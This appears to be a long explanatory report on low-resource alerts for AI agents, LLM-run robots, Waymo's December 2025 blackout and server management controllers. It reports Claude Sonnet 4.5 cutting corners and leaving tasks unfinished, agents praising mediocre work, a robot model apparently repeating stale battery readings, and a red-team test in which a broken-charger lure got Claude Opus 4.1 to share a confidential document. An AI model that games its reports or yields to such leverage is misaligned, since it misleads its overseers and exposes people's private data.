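The method works in Warehouse because the number of turns is known in advance. That number isn't known for the coding tasks, where Opus 4.7 took 12 turns on average and Qwen3-235B took 63. Token use per turn also rises as a coding agent works, because the agent sends the whole conversation back to the model each time. In a hypothetical run where each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model has processed 55,000 tokens after 10 turns, an average of 5,500 a turn. Multiplying that average by 40 predicts 220,000 tokens for a 40-turn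 run, but the true total is 820,000.

Providers charge much less for text that the model has already processed, but Bai and colleagues found that this reread text was still the largest cost in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's work. A better formula can correct a forecast for the growth in reread text, but the forecast still depends on a guess at the number of turns.

Records of earlier runs offer another starting point, though a rough one. Bai and colleagues ran each task four times with each model, and the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and thirty times as much in extreme cases. Experts' ratings of difficulty were not a good guide to token use. Of the tasks they expected a programmer to finish within 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (August 2026) reports that a cheap probe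 can predict the cost of a new coding task. Such a forecast could set the first threshold before the agent begins.

Once the agent is working, its behaviour gives further clues. Bai and colleagues found that agents in expensive runs repeatedly opened and edited the same files. For several of the costlier models, about half of all file actions were repeats. A program outside the agent could count these repeats in the agent's action log. The researchers did not test this as an alarm, and some expensive runs contain little repetition.

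### AgentStop

Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues tested an outside forecaster of this kind in *AGENTSTOP* (May 2026). They wanted to save battery on laptops that run their own language models. Their agent failed 406 of 500 SWE-bench tasks, and the average failed run used about 3 watt-hours, or 3% of a large laptop battery. AgentStop is designed to detect such runs early and end them.

AgentStop is a small statistical classifier, separate from the language model, that reads three signals. The first is the ten lowest probabilities among the tokens the model selected at each step. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software that runs it can record the probability of the one selected. Very low values suggest that the model was unsure. The second signal is the length of the output, and the third is how much text a step shares with the previous one, which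 can reveal that the agent is repeating itself.

The signals therefore come from the model's internal computation, not from any text it generates about its prospects. AgentStop's decision logic is separate from the agent and requires neither an estimate from the agent nor a person to act on the result. Its sensor is only partly independent, because the readings are a by-product of the model it monitors and AgentStop runs on the same laptop and battery.

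Unlike a separate fuel sensor, which works equally well with any engine, AgentStop works only if the model's uncertainty is informative. In tests with a model of 30 billion parameters, the classifier ranked a successful run above a failed one about 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a model of 1.7 billion parameters, it did no better than guessing because the low probabilities looked much the same in successful and failed runs.

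Even this modest accuracy was useful with the larger models. On the coding tasks, stopping runs after the fifth step would have cut wasted energy by 18% to 19% while losing fewer than 5% of the successful runs. On a set of questions that require several documents to answer, the saving exceeded 20%. The researchers calculated these savings from completed runs, much as Lin and colleagues did. They found that stopping too readily can increase waste, because the energy used on a run that would have succeeded then counts as wasted too.

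The classifier uses less than 0.01 milliwatt-hours each time it runs, which is negligible compared with the energy some models use to produce an estimate. But the operator has to collect labelled successes and failures and train a classifier for each combination of agent, task and step. Pham and colleagues do not know how well a trained classifier would transfer to other agents.

AgentStop estimates whether a run will succeed, but it does not read how much charge remains or forecast how much the run will use, so it is also not a low-battery alert. A complete alert would have to combine its estimate with a meter.

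### A model that expected to run out too soon

An agent that underestimates how much it still needs will warn too late. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite mistake about its context window. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025) reports that when the company moved its coding agent, Devin, to the new model, the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and gave very precise figures for these wrong estimates. When its estimate seemed to put it near the limit, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

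According to *Context windows*, an undated page of Anthropic's technical documentation, the company's interface automatically gives Sonnet 4.5 the size of its context window at the start and an updated count after each tool call, for example 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining. If Cognition's sessions in 2025 included these messages, the model misjudged how many tokens it had left despite having an exact count.

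Cognition first added reminders to the beginning and end of the prompt. It then got better results by enabling a one-million-token window but capping actual use at 200,000. The model behaved as though it had plenty of room, which improved its work. But this also meant that the model could not be relied on to warn of the real limit, since 190,000 tokens is far from the end of a one-million-token window, and only a counter outside the model could give that warning.

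The problem has faded in newer models. Anthropic wrote in an engineering post, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, that Sonnet 4.5 showed the behaviour so strongly that summarising the earlier conversation was not enough. The developers had to clear the context window and hand the work to a fresh agent. The behaviour was largely gone in Opus 4.5, and they dropped the resets. This is a developer's account of its own product, and it includes no measurements of how accurately either model judged its remaining space.

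The same post gives a reason to separate the forecaster from the worker. Agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate evaluating agent was also lenient at first, and sometimes found real faults but approved the work anyway. But the developers found it much easier to make the evaluator sceptical than to make the working agent self-critical. The agents were judging software quality, not budgets, so the lesson applies only by analogy.

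### Countdowns and spending caps

Providers have begun to build budgets into their platforms. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a trial feature, with a version label from March 2026, that shows certain newer Claude models a running countdown of the tokens left for a whole task. The budget is advisory and is meant to help the model prioritise and finish in an orderly way. One of the supported models is Opus 4.7, which tended to be optimistic in the test by Lin and colleagues even though the prompt gave its limit and past use. A countdown may well help such a model pace itself, but it shows only how many tokens remain, and the model's weakness was in forecasting whether they would be enough.

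A spending cap does not depend on the model's judgement. *Budgets* (Avilla, July 2026), a guide for developers, explains how to set one for an agent that runs on Anthropic's servers. The platform tracks the session's total token cost. When the total reaches the cap, it pauses the session and gives "budget_reached" as the reason. The agent's files and conversation stay intact, and the operator can raise the cap.

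The platform counts spending, compares it with the cap and pauses the session, all outside the model, so this is closer to an independent alert than anything an agent reports about itself. But the pause gives no lead time, because it comes only when the money has run out. The platform also reports spending while the session runs, so an operator could write a program that sends a warning at, say, 70% of the cap. Whether 70% is early enough depends on what the task still needs, which the platform's count does not measure.

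## Robots run by language models when the battery is low

In some robots, a language model decides where to go and what to do, while ordinary software drives the motors and reads the battery. Two experiments also left the model to decide whether to return to the charger when the battery ran low. A simulated farm robot recharged in time, although it could respond to the low battery only between actions. A real office robot could not dock with its charger, and its model produced two sensible reports followed by pages of theatrical distress.

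### A farm robot that recharged in time

In *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026), Lima, Vinci and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to plan the actions of two robots. Mobipick is an indoor robot with an arm, and Valdemar is a farm robot that drives to set points and scans plants. They tested low-battery behaviour only on Valdemar, and only in simulation.

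Software compared the battery charge with preset thresholds and gave the model one of three words, "okay", "low" or "critical", instead of the percentage. The model received this word only when it called a tool that returned a snapshot of the robot's state. Another tool returned any events since the last check, such as an emergency stop. The model issued one command at a time, such as driving to a point or docking, and waited for the result.

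For the low-battery test, the researchers asked the robot to scan three points that required a lot of driving. They started it with little charge and made the battery drain faster, so that its status would change to "low" during the mission. In repeated trials, the model interrupted the mission and sent the robot back to the shelter to dock and charge until the battery was "okay". The robot then resumed where it had stopped, finished the scans and returned. The paper does not give the number of trials, and it presents the experiments as a proof of concept.

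These results look much better than those of the agents that had to judge whether their token budgets would be enough, but o3 had an easier job. Ordinary software had already decided what counted as low, so o3 only had to respond to a word.

The three words also give only a rough measure of charge, since "low" covers both a robot that has just crossed the threshold and one that is almost "critical". The model cannot determine from "low" whether the robot has enough charge for one last scan nearby. For the same reason, the threshold has to leave enough charge to return from the farthest point on the route, even when the robot is next to its shelter.

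The model also chose different charging targets in different runs, usually 80%, 90% or 100%, because its instructions did not set one. Charging a 144 Wh battery to 100% instead of 80% gives the robot almost another hour of work at 30 watts. An operator therefore could not predict how long the robot would work before its next low-battery alert.

### The cost of polling

The main flaw Lima and colleagues report is that the model has to poll for events and can do so only between actions. If the battery falls below the threshold early in a long drive, the robot keeps driving, possibly away from the shelter, and the model can't respond until the drive ends.

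The robot in the earlier threshold example drew at most 30 watts and needed an alert with 20.5 Wh left. If a long drive delays the response by 15 minutes, the robot uses another 7.5 Wh, and the threshold rises to 28 Wh. If it spends those 15 minutes driving directly away from its charger, the trip back could also take 15 minutes longer, which would raise the threshold to 35.5 Wh, or about 25% of a 144 Wh battery instead of 14%.

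Even this assumes that the model checks the battery as soon as the drive ends, and o3 did not check reliably. The prompt specified when to check for events, gave examples, and listed past mistakes to avoid, including repeated checks. The model still checked at irregular intervals, sometimes several times in quick succession, and several rounds of changes to the prompt did not fix this. A safe threshold depends on the longest possible delay, and nobody can calculate that delay if the model may skip a check.

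According to Lima and colleagues, interrupting the robot would require a program that watches for events while the robot is moving and commands that can be cancelled partway through. Most frameworks for language-model agents have no general way to stop a command once it has started. The alternative is to split long actions into short segments. With two-minute segments, the drive would add only 1 Wh to the threshold instead of 7.5 Wh. However, the robot's own software would have to make the check after each segment, because o3 might skip it.

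Mobipick already had one signal that worked without waiting for the model, its emergency stop. In one experiment, o3 planned a grasp that would have driven the arm into the table, and a user pressed the stop, which kept the arm from moving. The model detected this at its next event check and sent no more movement commands until the user released the stop. In another experiment, tension in a cable on the arm triggered the stop. A battery monitor could likewise interrupt the robot first and inform the model afterwards.

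Driving home is more complicated than stopping, though. Valdemar must not drive around inside its shelter and has to reach a particular entry position before it docks. Mobipick has to retract its arm before it moves. In the DFKI system, these rules were in the model's prompt, so an automatic return would need its own version of them. An onboard monitor could also send the robot home if its internet connection failed, when the robot could not reach o3 because the model runs on remote servers.

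A robot still needs a battery monitor even if its charging stops are planned before departure. *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* (2026) describes a draft plan for building a wall in which the robot picks up a part with 25% of its charge left, then travels to the building site and arrives with 0%. The plan repeats the mistake a few steps later. In a version corrected by Meta's model Llama 4, the robot goes to the charger instead, but it also arrives there with 0%. The corrected plan is technically valid because the calculated charge never falls below zero, but a real robot that followed it would have no margin for a detour or an inaccurate gauge.

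### An office robot that could not dock

The second experiment used a real robot, a small wheeled machine called a TurtleBot 4 with a camera and a laser scanner. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models could use it to run errands in the office of their company, Andon Labs. At each step the model chose one action, such as driving a certain distance, taking a photograph or docking. A status tool reported the battery level and whether the robot was docked. The model could also read and send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service.

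The main benchmark consisted of six delivery tasks, including one in which the model only had to "pass the butter". The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the runs, while people steering the same robot completed 95%. Every run began with enough charge, so these scores don't measure how the models handle a low battery.

In one task, the robot had to deliver butter and wait until the recipient confirmed taking it. The models did this in only 3 of 30 runs. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and gave the command to dock six seconds later. A robot that asks someone to repair its charger also has to wait for an answer, and the benchmark suggests that these models would often have failed to wait.

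The low-battery incident happened while the researchers were still developing the test. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had instructions to redock the robot, but the battery was running down and the charging dock malfunctioned. The model's first reply was a good report that gave the charge as 19%, noted that the docking attempt had timed out, and suggested that someone might need to move the robot closer to the dock. After a second failure, the model added that the battery was at 14.11 volts with a current of −0.91 amps and recommended checking whether the dock had power.

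Each time, the model received the same instruction to redock, apparently from an automatic loop. By loop 21, in the model's own numbering, its output included the phrase "system meltdown", followed later by a request for an exorcist for the robot. Later entries included a therapy session and a musical about docking. The output still contained battery readings, but with labels such as "emotional_baggage" and "childhood_trauma" attached.

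### What the log revealed about the battery

Someone reading the log could have estimated how much time was left. The negative current means that the battery was discharging, and 0.91 amps at 14.11 volts is a drain of about 12.8 watts. According to iRobot, which makes the robot's base, the battery holds 26 Wh, so 19% is about 4.9 Wh. Recent versions of the base's software switch the robot off when the charge falls below 2%, so at a constant drain the robot had about 21 minutes left. The log that Sharrock and colleagues print doesn't include the time left, which is the most useful thing a low-battery warning could contain.

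The later readings are also hard to believe. At 12.8 watts, the battery loses one percentage point about every 73 seconds, yet the entry for loop 25 shows the same charge, voltage and current as after the second attempt. For the charge to stay at 19%, 23 attempts would have had to take about three seconds each, which is hardly possible if each involved a docking timeout and a long passage of text. The model had probably stopped calling the status tool and was copying its old figures, although a gauge that had stopped updating would have produced the same log entries.

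Someone reading the log at loop 25 could therefore tell that the robot had been at 19% at some point, was losing charge and could not dock, but not what its current charge was or when it had last been measured. A timestamped list of readings, written by the software that took them, would have been more useful.

The first two reports were clear enough to act on, but they may have stayed in the log, where they would not have alerted anyone. The printed log contains no message to Slack, and Sharrock and colleagues describe finding the theatrical text when they went through the model's internal reasoning.

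The researchers could not reproduce the outburst with newer models, though Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how current models behave under pressure. However, the set-up gave the model no way to contact a person, and that fault could affect a better-behaved model too.

The robot also had warnings that did not involve the model. TurtleBot's manual describes a battery light controlled by the robot's own software, and iRobot describes a ring of lights on the base. The last column of this table assumes a steady drain of 12.8 watts:

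| Charge | Signal or action | Minutes until the base switches off |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | The TurtleBot's light turns red | 22 |
| 12% | The light starts to blink | 12 |
| 10% | The ring on the base pulses red | 10 |
| 3% | The ring spins red | 1 |
| 2% | The base switches itself off | 0 |

If the robot was running its standard software, a red light was already on at 19%. The model's output could not directly affect the light, but someone had to be in the room to see it. The light also takes its battery reading from the base. If the status tool did too, a wrong reading would have misled both the model and anyone watching the light, as the faulty gauge did on the Tuninter aircraft.

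The battery pack also disconnects itself when its voltage falls to 10.8 volts, whatever the robot's software is doing. This cutoff is the most independent part of the system, but it protects the battery and gives no warning. Afterwards, the pack may not charge until someone has removed it from the robot for at least fifteen minutes. The earlier switch-off at 2% is meant to make this less likely.

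### Offering a repair in exchange for a secret

The incident gave the researchers the idea of using a low battery to pressure a model. They let the battery run down, made the model believe the charger was broken, and offered a repair if it did something undesirable. In their example, the robot had to share a picture of a laptop at an empty desk, with a document about layoffs on the screen that was clearly marked confidential.

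Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture. Sharrock and colleagues caution that the model may not have understood the content was confidential. Its message described the screen as showing what looked like an email inbox, which supports this.

GPT-5 declined to read out or share the text on the screen, citing security. The user said he would come and close the laptop if the model told him where it was. GPT-5 described the desk and its position in the office, and offered to sound a chime to help him find it.

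These results do not show that the low battery made either model more compliant, because the paper reports no comparison with the same request to a robot with a full battery and a working charger. It also does not report how often the researchers ran the test. In the exchanges it prints, the user asks the robot to go to a colleague's desk and describe what is there, and nobody mentions a repair. GPT-5 ends by announcing that it will return to the dock to recharge, which is odd if it was treating the charger as broken. It revealed the laptop's location in response to a plausible offer of help, and that kind of deception works just as well on a robot with a full battery.

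Still, the researchers' concern is reasonable. If a model has to find its own power, anyone who controls the charger has something to offer it. An attacker may not need to control the charger, because a convincing lie about it could be enough. A separate battery monitor would weaken this leverage. If the monitor sent the robot to the dock and reported any failure to charge, the model would have no reason to bargain for a repair. The model could also check claims about the charger against the monitor's readings. But the report would have to go to known maintenance staff, since the person on Slack in this test was playing the attacker.

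All the models in the two experiments are now old. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that OpenAI's much newer Astra can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm. That is evidence of greater skill with robots, but the article does not describe a test with a failing battery. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on language models that operate robots, predicts that their current limitations can be overcome, but warns that they may be less reliable than established robotic systems for safety-critical work.

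### Monitors that send the robot home

Established systems usually do not rely on a planner to decide when to recharge. According to iRobot's *Overview of the Roomba® i Series battery and charging*, the vacuum cleaner returns to its charging base by itself when the battery is running low. The TurtleBot's mobile base uses the same type of battery, but iRobot merely advises developers to send the robot back to charge at about 10%. In Butter-Bench, the developers left the docking command to the language model.

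*Zeroth wants to sell you a robot to follow you around* (Jacobs) describes the M1, a small home robot that runs Google's Gemini and returns to its dock automatically when power is low. A buyer would need to know whether Gemini or separate software triggers the return, because if Gemini does, the robot could fail to return when Gemini fails.

Automatic responses matter even more for drones, which fall if the battery runs out in flight. According to ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe*, a guide to a widely used autopilot program, a low battery sets off a buzzer and flashing lights, and "Low Battery!" appears on the operator's screen if the radio link is working. The drone then does whatever the operator chose beforehand, such as landing or returning to its launch point, without waiting for a reply.

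The farm robot would have benefited from a rule that accounts for distance. PX4 is another autopilot program, and its *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* recommends a setting that brings the drone back at a critical charge level, lands it at an emergency level, and includes a "distance-aware return". Freefly Systems' *emergency procedures* describe a similar arrangement, with a warning at 30% and a return at 20%. An estimate of the time needed to fly home can also trigger the return. With such a rule, Valdemar could keep scanning near its shelter at a charge that would send it home from the far end of a field.

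This checks only whether the battery has enough charge for the journey home, so a planner is still useful for deciding which scans to drop. Freefly Systems also warns that the pilot remains responsible for watching the battery.

The usual argument against an automatic response is that it will also act on a false reading. Sentera's *Critical Battery* describes another drone whose autopilot can read the charge as 1% and trigger the failsafe if the battery is not fully seated. A person or a language model might treat a sudden fall from 90% to 1% as suspect, but a simple threshold triggers the response anyway. An unnecessary trip to the charger usually only wastes a ground robot's time. An unnecessary landing can be more serious for a drone, so a second sensor or a check for impossible jumps is more useful on a drone.

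An automatic return also works only if the robot can carry it out. ArduPilot cannot bring a drone back without a good estimate of its position, and the office robot could not have charged at a dock that did not work. The office robot's monitor would have needed a person's help. At 19% battery, ordinary software could have sent a message to someone responsible for the robot, saying that two docking attempts had failed and about 21 minutes of power remained.

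## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

The driverless taxis of Alphabet's Waymo can send questions to remote staff, unlike the office robot that could not dock, which had no way to contact a person. On 20 December 2025, after a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark, the taxis sent more questions than staff could answer in time. Some stood at dark intersections waiting for a reply and held up other traffic. They lacked scope to act without help, not endurance, since they could still drive.

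### How remote assistance works

In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Waymo says that its remote staff neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. The driving software sends a request for help when it detects an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could safely proceed. The request goes to an available agent trained and certified for that type of question, who replies with information or a suggestion, such as a path around an obstacle. The software checks the suggestion against current conditions and follows or rejects it, and the agent returns to a shared pool.

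The exchange takes seconds on average, and distance adds little delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way transmission time of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A long wait therefore usually means no agent is free. Waymo also told the senator that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), it sometimes also asks an agent to confirm that it should go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the two state bodies that regulate robotaxis, that the car waits until an agent deals with its request.

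A car that loses contact with the remote staff can also drive itself to a suitable place and pull over. But a car waiting in a long queue for an answer has not lost contact, so the delay does not necessarily trigger this fallback. A time limit on the wait could trigger it, although a car at the front of a line of traffic may have to make the crossing it asked about before it can pull over.

### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

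Waymo's filing gives the company's timeline. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency management departments, gives the city's account. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, and Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reprints the Chronicle's article.

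| Time (p.m.) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3:00 | Emergency dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline | SFMTA |
| 4:00 | Waymo tells the Chronicle that its cars are still serving the city | Mass Transit |
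| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level | Waymo |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:46 | The mayor texts Mawakana about a car blocking a fire engine | Mass Transit |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 | Reports of Waymo cars causing problems reach their peak | SFMTA |
| 8:24 | Mawakana tells the mayor that all the locations are clear | Mass Transit |

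Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours of the power cut, but the city's records include a blocked fire crew at 2:20 p.m. and hotline calls from about 3:00. These accounts could both be true if the early problems were few or had causes other than dark signals.

Most of the fleet-wide numbers come from Waymo alone. The company counted 829 cars that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and more than 7,000 successful crossings of dark signals that day. It also logged 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds in which, by the CPUC's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo first claimed the data on stops were confidential, then released the total but not the times and places the city would need to check it.

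The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, but that figure counts stops, not cars. Waymo had 829 cars in the area, so some must have stopped more than once. Not every stop happened at a dark traffic signal, since Waymo's total includes delays caused by congestion and other drivers' behaviour.

The city's own count is much smaller, at 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The SFMTA considers the count too low because staff were busy with the emergency and did not record everything.

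### Why the requests arrived together

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. It plans staffing from past requests by city and time of day, and from projected trips and mileage. This works well when cars run into trouble independently, such as when one meets a blocked lane and another a confusing building site, because the total number of requests stays fairly steady even though nobody can predict which car will need help next.

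A power cut removes that independence because hundreds of cars face the same problem. As with the faulty gauge on the Tuninter aircraft, a single cause had several effects. The failure that darkened the signals also cut power at Waymo's facilities, and it may have disrupted the cars' connection to the remote staff. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the 5G mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base.

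In its filing, Waymo instead attributes the delays to the volume of requests. CBS adds that most cars pulled over and 63 stayed in intersections awaiting commands, but that number may not be reliable, because the SFCTA gives 63 as the minimum number of cars that people had to retrieve, and Waymo says some of those had parked out of the way of traffic. The network may well have failed in places, but there is stronger published evidence that staff were overloaded.

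An invented example shows how fast such a queue can grow. Suppose the agents can answer 100 requests an hour and normally receive 60. A power cut then raises the number to 300 an hour. Over the next 30 minutes, 150 requests arrive and the agents answer 50, which leaves 100 cars waiting:

backlog = (300 − 100) × 0.5 = 100

If the agents answer in order of arrival, a car that joins the queue at this point waits an hour. Even if the rate then falls straight back to 60 an hour, the agents can reduce the backlog by only 40 requests an hour. They need another two and a half hours to clear it, so half an hour of excess demand causes three hours of delays in total.

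The example assumes that every request needs an answer and that no car resolves its own question while it waits. Real queues would be shorter if some cars did. But waiting cars can also make a stoppage worse by slowing the traffic around them. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Staff may then need to free particular cars first, which is hard if remote assistance handles each car separately.

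### What an alert outside the cars could measure

The traffic signals' power supply would have given the earliest warning, because the first signals failed five hours before requests surged at about sunset. A city or utility could monitor that supply without relying on any car. But if Waymo's cars coped for most of those five hours, a count of dark signals would not have shown when the agents would fall behind. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the scale of the blackout and the software's caution had together caused the trouble, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

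Such an alert would also need a forecast of how long the power cut will last. Waymo suspended its service around the time it became clear that PG&E, the power company, had been too optimistic about restoring electricity.

The rate of requests measures the load on the agents more directly. In the example, agents normally receive five requests in five minutes, but 25 during the surge. An alert set at 15 would sound within three minutes, when only about ten cars are waiting.

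Waiting time is a slower signal if the monitor measures it only from requests that agents have already answered. Thirty minutes into the example, agents are answering cars that joined the queue at minute 10 and have waited 20 minutes, but a car joining now faces an hour's wait. A monitor should also use the length of the queue, because dividing the number of waiting cars by the rate of answers shows the hour-long wait immediately.

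Both measures still depend on the cars to send requests. If the mobile network fails, fewer requests arrive, so the load appears to fall just as the cars lose access to help. An operator could detect this with a regular heartbeat signal from each car. The request rate also omits cars that misread an intersection and drive on without requesting help. A software update that makes cars request help less often lowers the rate whether or not they have become better at crossing intersections.

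Long stops and manual retrievals are harder to miss, but they reveal a problem late, and a two-minute stop counts the same as a forty-minute one under the 120-second threshold. An operator judging how much a car can handle alone would need to know how many dark traffic lights it met, how often it asked for help, how often it needed that help and how long it blocked the road. Waymo's totals of 7,000 crossings and 1,593 stops don't give a failure rate, because many of the stops had other causes.

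### The warnings that reached Waymo

The city's dispatchers tried to alert Waymo to stuck cars by calling its hotline for emergency services 31 times. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in all, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. According to the SFCTA, Waymo said at the hearing that the surge in requests from cars, which had left the cars stuck, had also delayed answers on the hotline.

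The mayor reached Mawakana personally, texting her nine minutes before the suspension. He later told reporters that he had also phoned to ask her to get the cars off the road immediately. It is unclear whether Waymo would have stopped at the same time without him. The SFMTA describes a similar episode in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text.

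Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having problems. He called the event an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. Waymo's Sam Cooper said at the hearing that the company did not cancel trips immediately because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations.

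Suspending service early can inconvenience passengers for an outage the cars could have handled, and Waymo reports that its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages. But if the suspension comes late, problems can continue after it. Mawakana told the mayor that the reported locations had cleared before 7 p.m., about an hour after the suspension, but the city was still receiving many reports until 8. The alert has to come early enough to allow for this delay as well as the time needed to decide, just as a robot's battery threshold has to allow for the drive home.

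### Changes in 2026

Waymo told the CPUC in January that it had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It had also built a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. In the invented example, cutting requests by two-thirds would bring them down to the agents' capacity and stop the queue from growing. Tripling the number of agents would also stop the queue from growing, but the agents would have little to do on an ordinary day.

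The SFCTA adds that Waymo gave its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling urgent problems first. At the hearing, the company declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, what its ratio of remote staff to cars was, or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

The SFMTA asked the CPUC to make companies write emergency plans, consult local agencies about them and test them in joint exercises. It wanted the requirements to grow with fleet size. It also asked for data on the number, length and location of stops, which would let a city check whether a plan works.

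In April, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules, described in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds. Local officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report immobilised vehicles. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

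An answer within 30 seconds would have saved the dispatchers a great deal of time in December, but it does not by itself free a car that is waiting for an agent or cannot get through traffic. Three days after the provisions took effect, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the Fourth of July fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power while they were stuck and needed towing.

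Lurie then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Marking a region as blacked out helps with dark signals but not with floods, so an alert tied to one kind of request would miss a new kind of emergency.

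### Whether the cars should decide more by themselves

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues that the traffic jams could have cleared if the cars had not needed human confirmation. The 7,000 crossings give his argument some support, as does the fact that the software may request confirmation even when the car could proceed without it. If most confirmations only approve what the car would have done anyway, they add delay and little safety. A car that doesn't need confirmation also doesn't have to wait in a queue for it, however large the emergency.

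The argument for confirmation is that a car that enters an intersection at the wrong moment can injure someone, while one that waits unnecessarily blocks a road. Intersections with dark signals are also harder to cross in a widespread outage than ordinary four-way stops, because roads are congested and police may be directing traffic by hand. Waymo's count of successful crossings does not show how the cars would have done without help at the intersections where they asked for it, which were probably harder.

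Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that remote staff exist for when the system does not respond as it should, and that regulators should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Extra staff would shorten the queue, but they can also give the cars bad advice. All the companies Senator Markey questioned claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous suggestions, but his office reports that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

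Waymo's blackout marking is a compromise in which one decision about a whole region can replace hundreds of separate confirmations. It suits situations where many cars face the same question, and it leaves agents free for unusual cases, such as a car in the path of an ambulance. But a mistake in the marking would affect every car in the region at once.

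## Management controllers in AI servers

Counting requests for help, as Waymo does, works only while the cars can send them. Many data-centre servers can raise an alert without any message from the software they run, because they contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard that reads the server's sensors. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026), Cisco's version has its own firmware and network address, so administrators can monitor and control the server even when its operating system is not running.

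A baseboard management controller (BMC) is the closest existing equivalent of a hardware-level low-resource alert for AI. It can detect physical shortages, such as a failed power supply, but cannot measure an agent's token budget. It shares parts with the server and may accept commands from it. A security flaw can also give an intruder control of the alert.

### How an alert leaves the server

Cisco (2026) describes such an alert system in its guide to the UCS C880A M8, a server with eight Nvidia B300 AI processors. The main chassis has 324 sensors, one of which measures the surrounding air temperature. In one of the guide's test events, this sensor's reading reaches 41 degrees and crosses the upper critical threshold.

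In a real event of this kind, the BMC would compare the reading with the threshold and write the time, severity and sensor in its event log. An event filter would then check whether the owner had asked for alerts for this sensor type and severity. If so, an alert policy would select a destination, and the BMC would send the alert over the management network. Once the temperature fell, the BMC would log that the condition had cleared.

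BMCs communicate through two main standards, the older Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI) and the newer Redfish, which uses ordinary web requests. On the Cisco server, the event filters can send an email or a short SNMP message, which network-monitoring programs can read. Through Redfish, a program can keep a connection open and receive events as they happen, or register a web address to which the BMC sends each one.

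Cisco treats setting up email and SNMP alerts as optional. If an owner skips it and no program subscribes through Redfish, the BMC can log a critical temperature without alerting anyone.

A program can also poll the BMC. Cisco suggests reading the sensors every 30 to 60 seconds and the logs every two to five minutes. The sensor readings can miss a temperature that crosses the threshold for ten seconds between them, but the program can still find the log entry a few minutes later.

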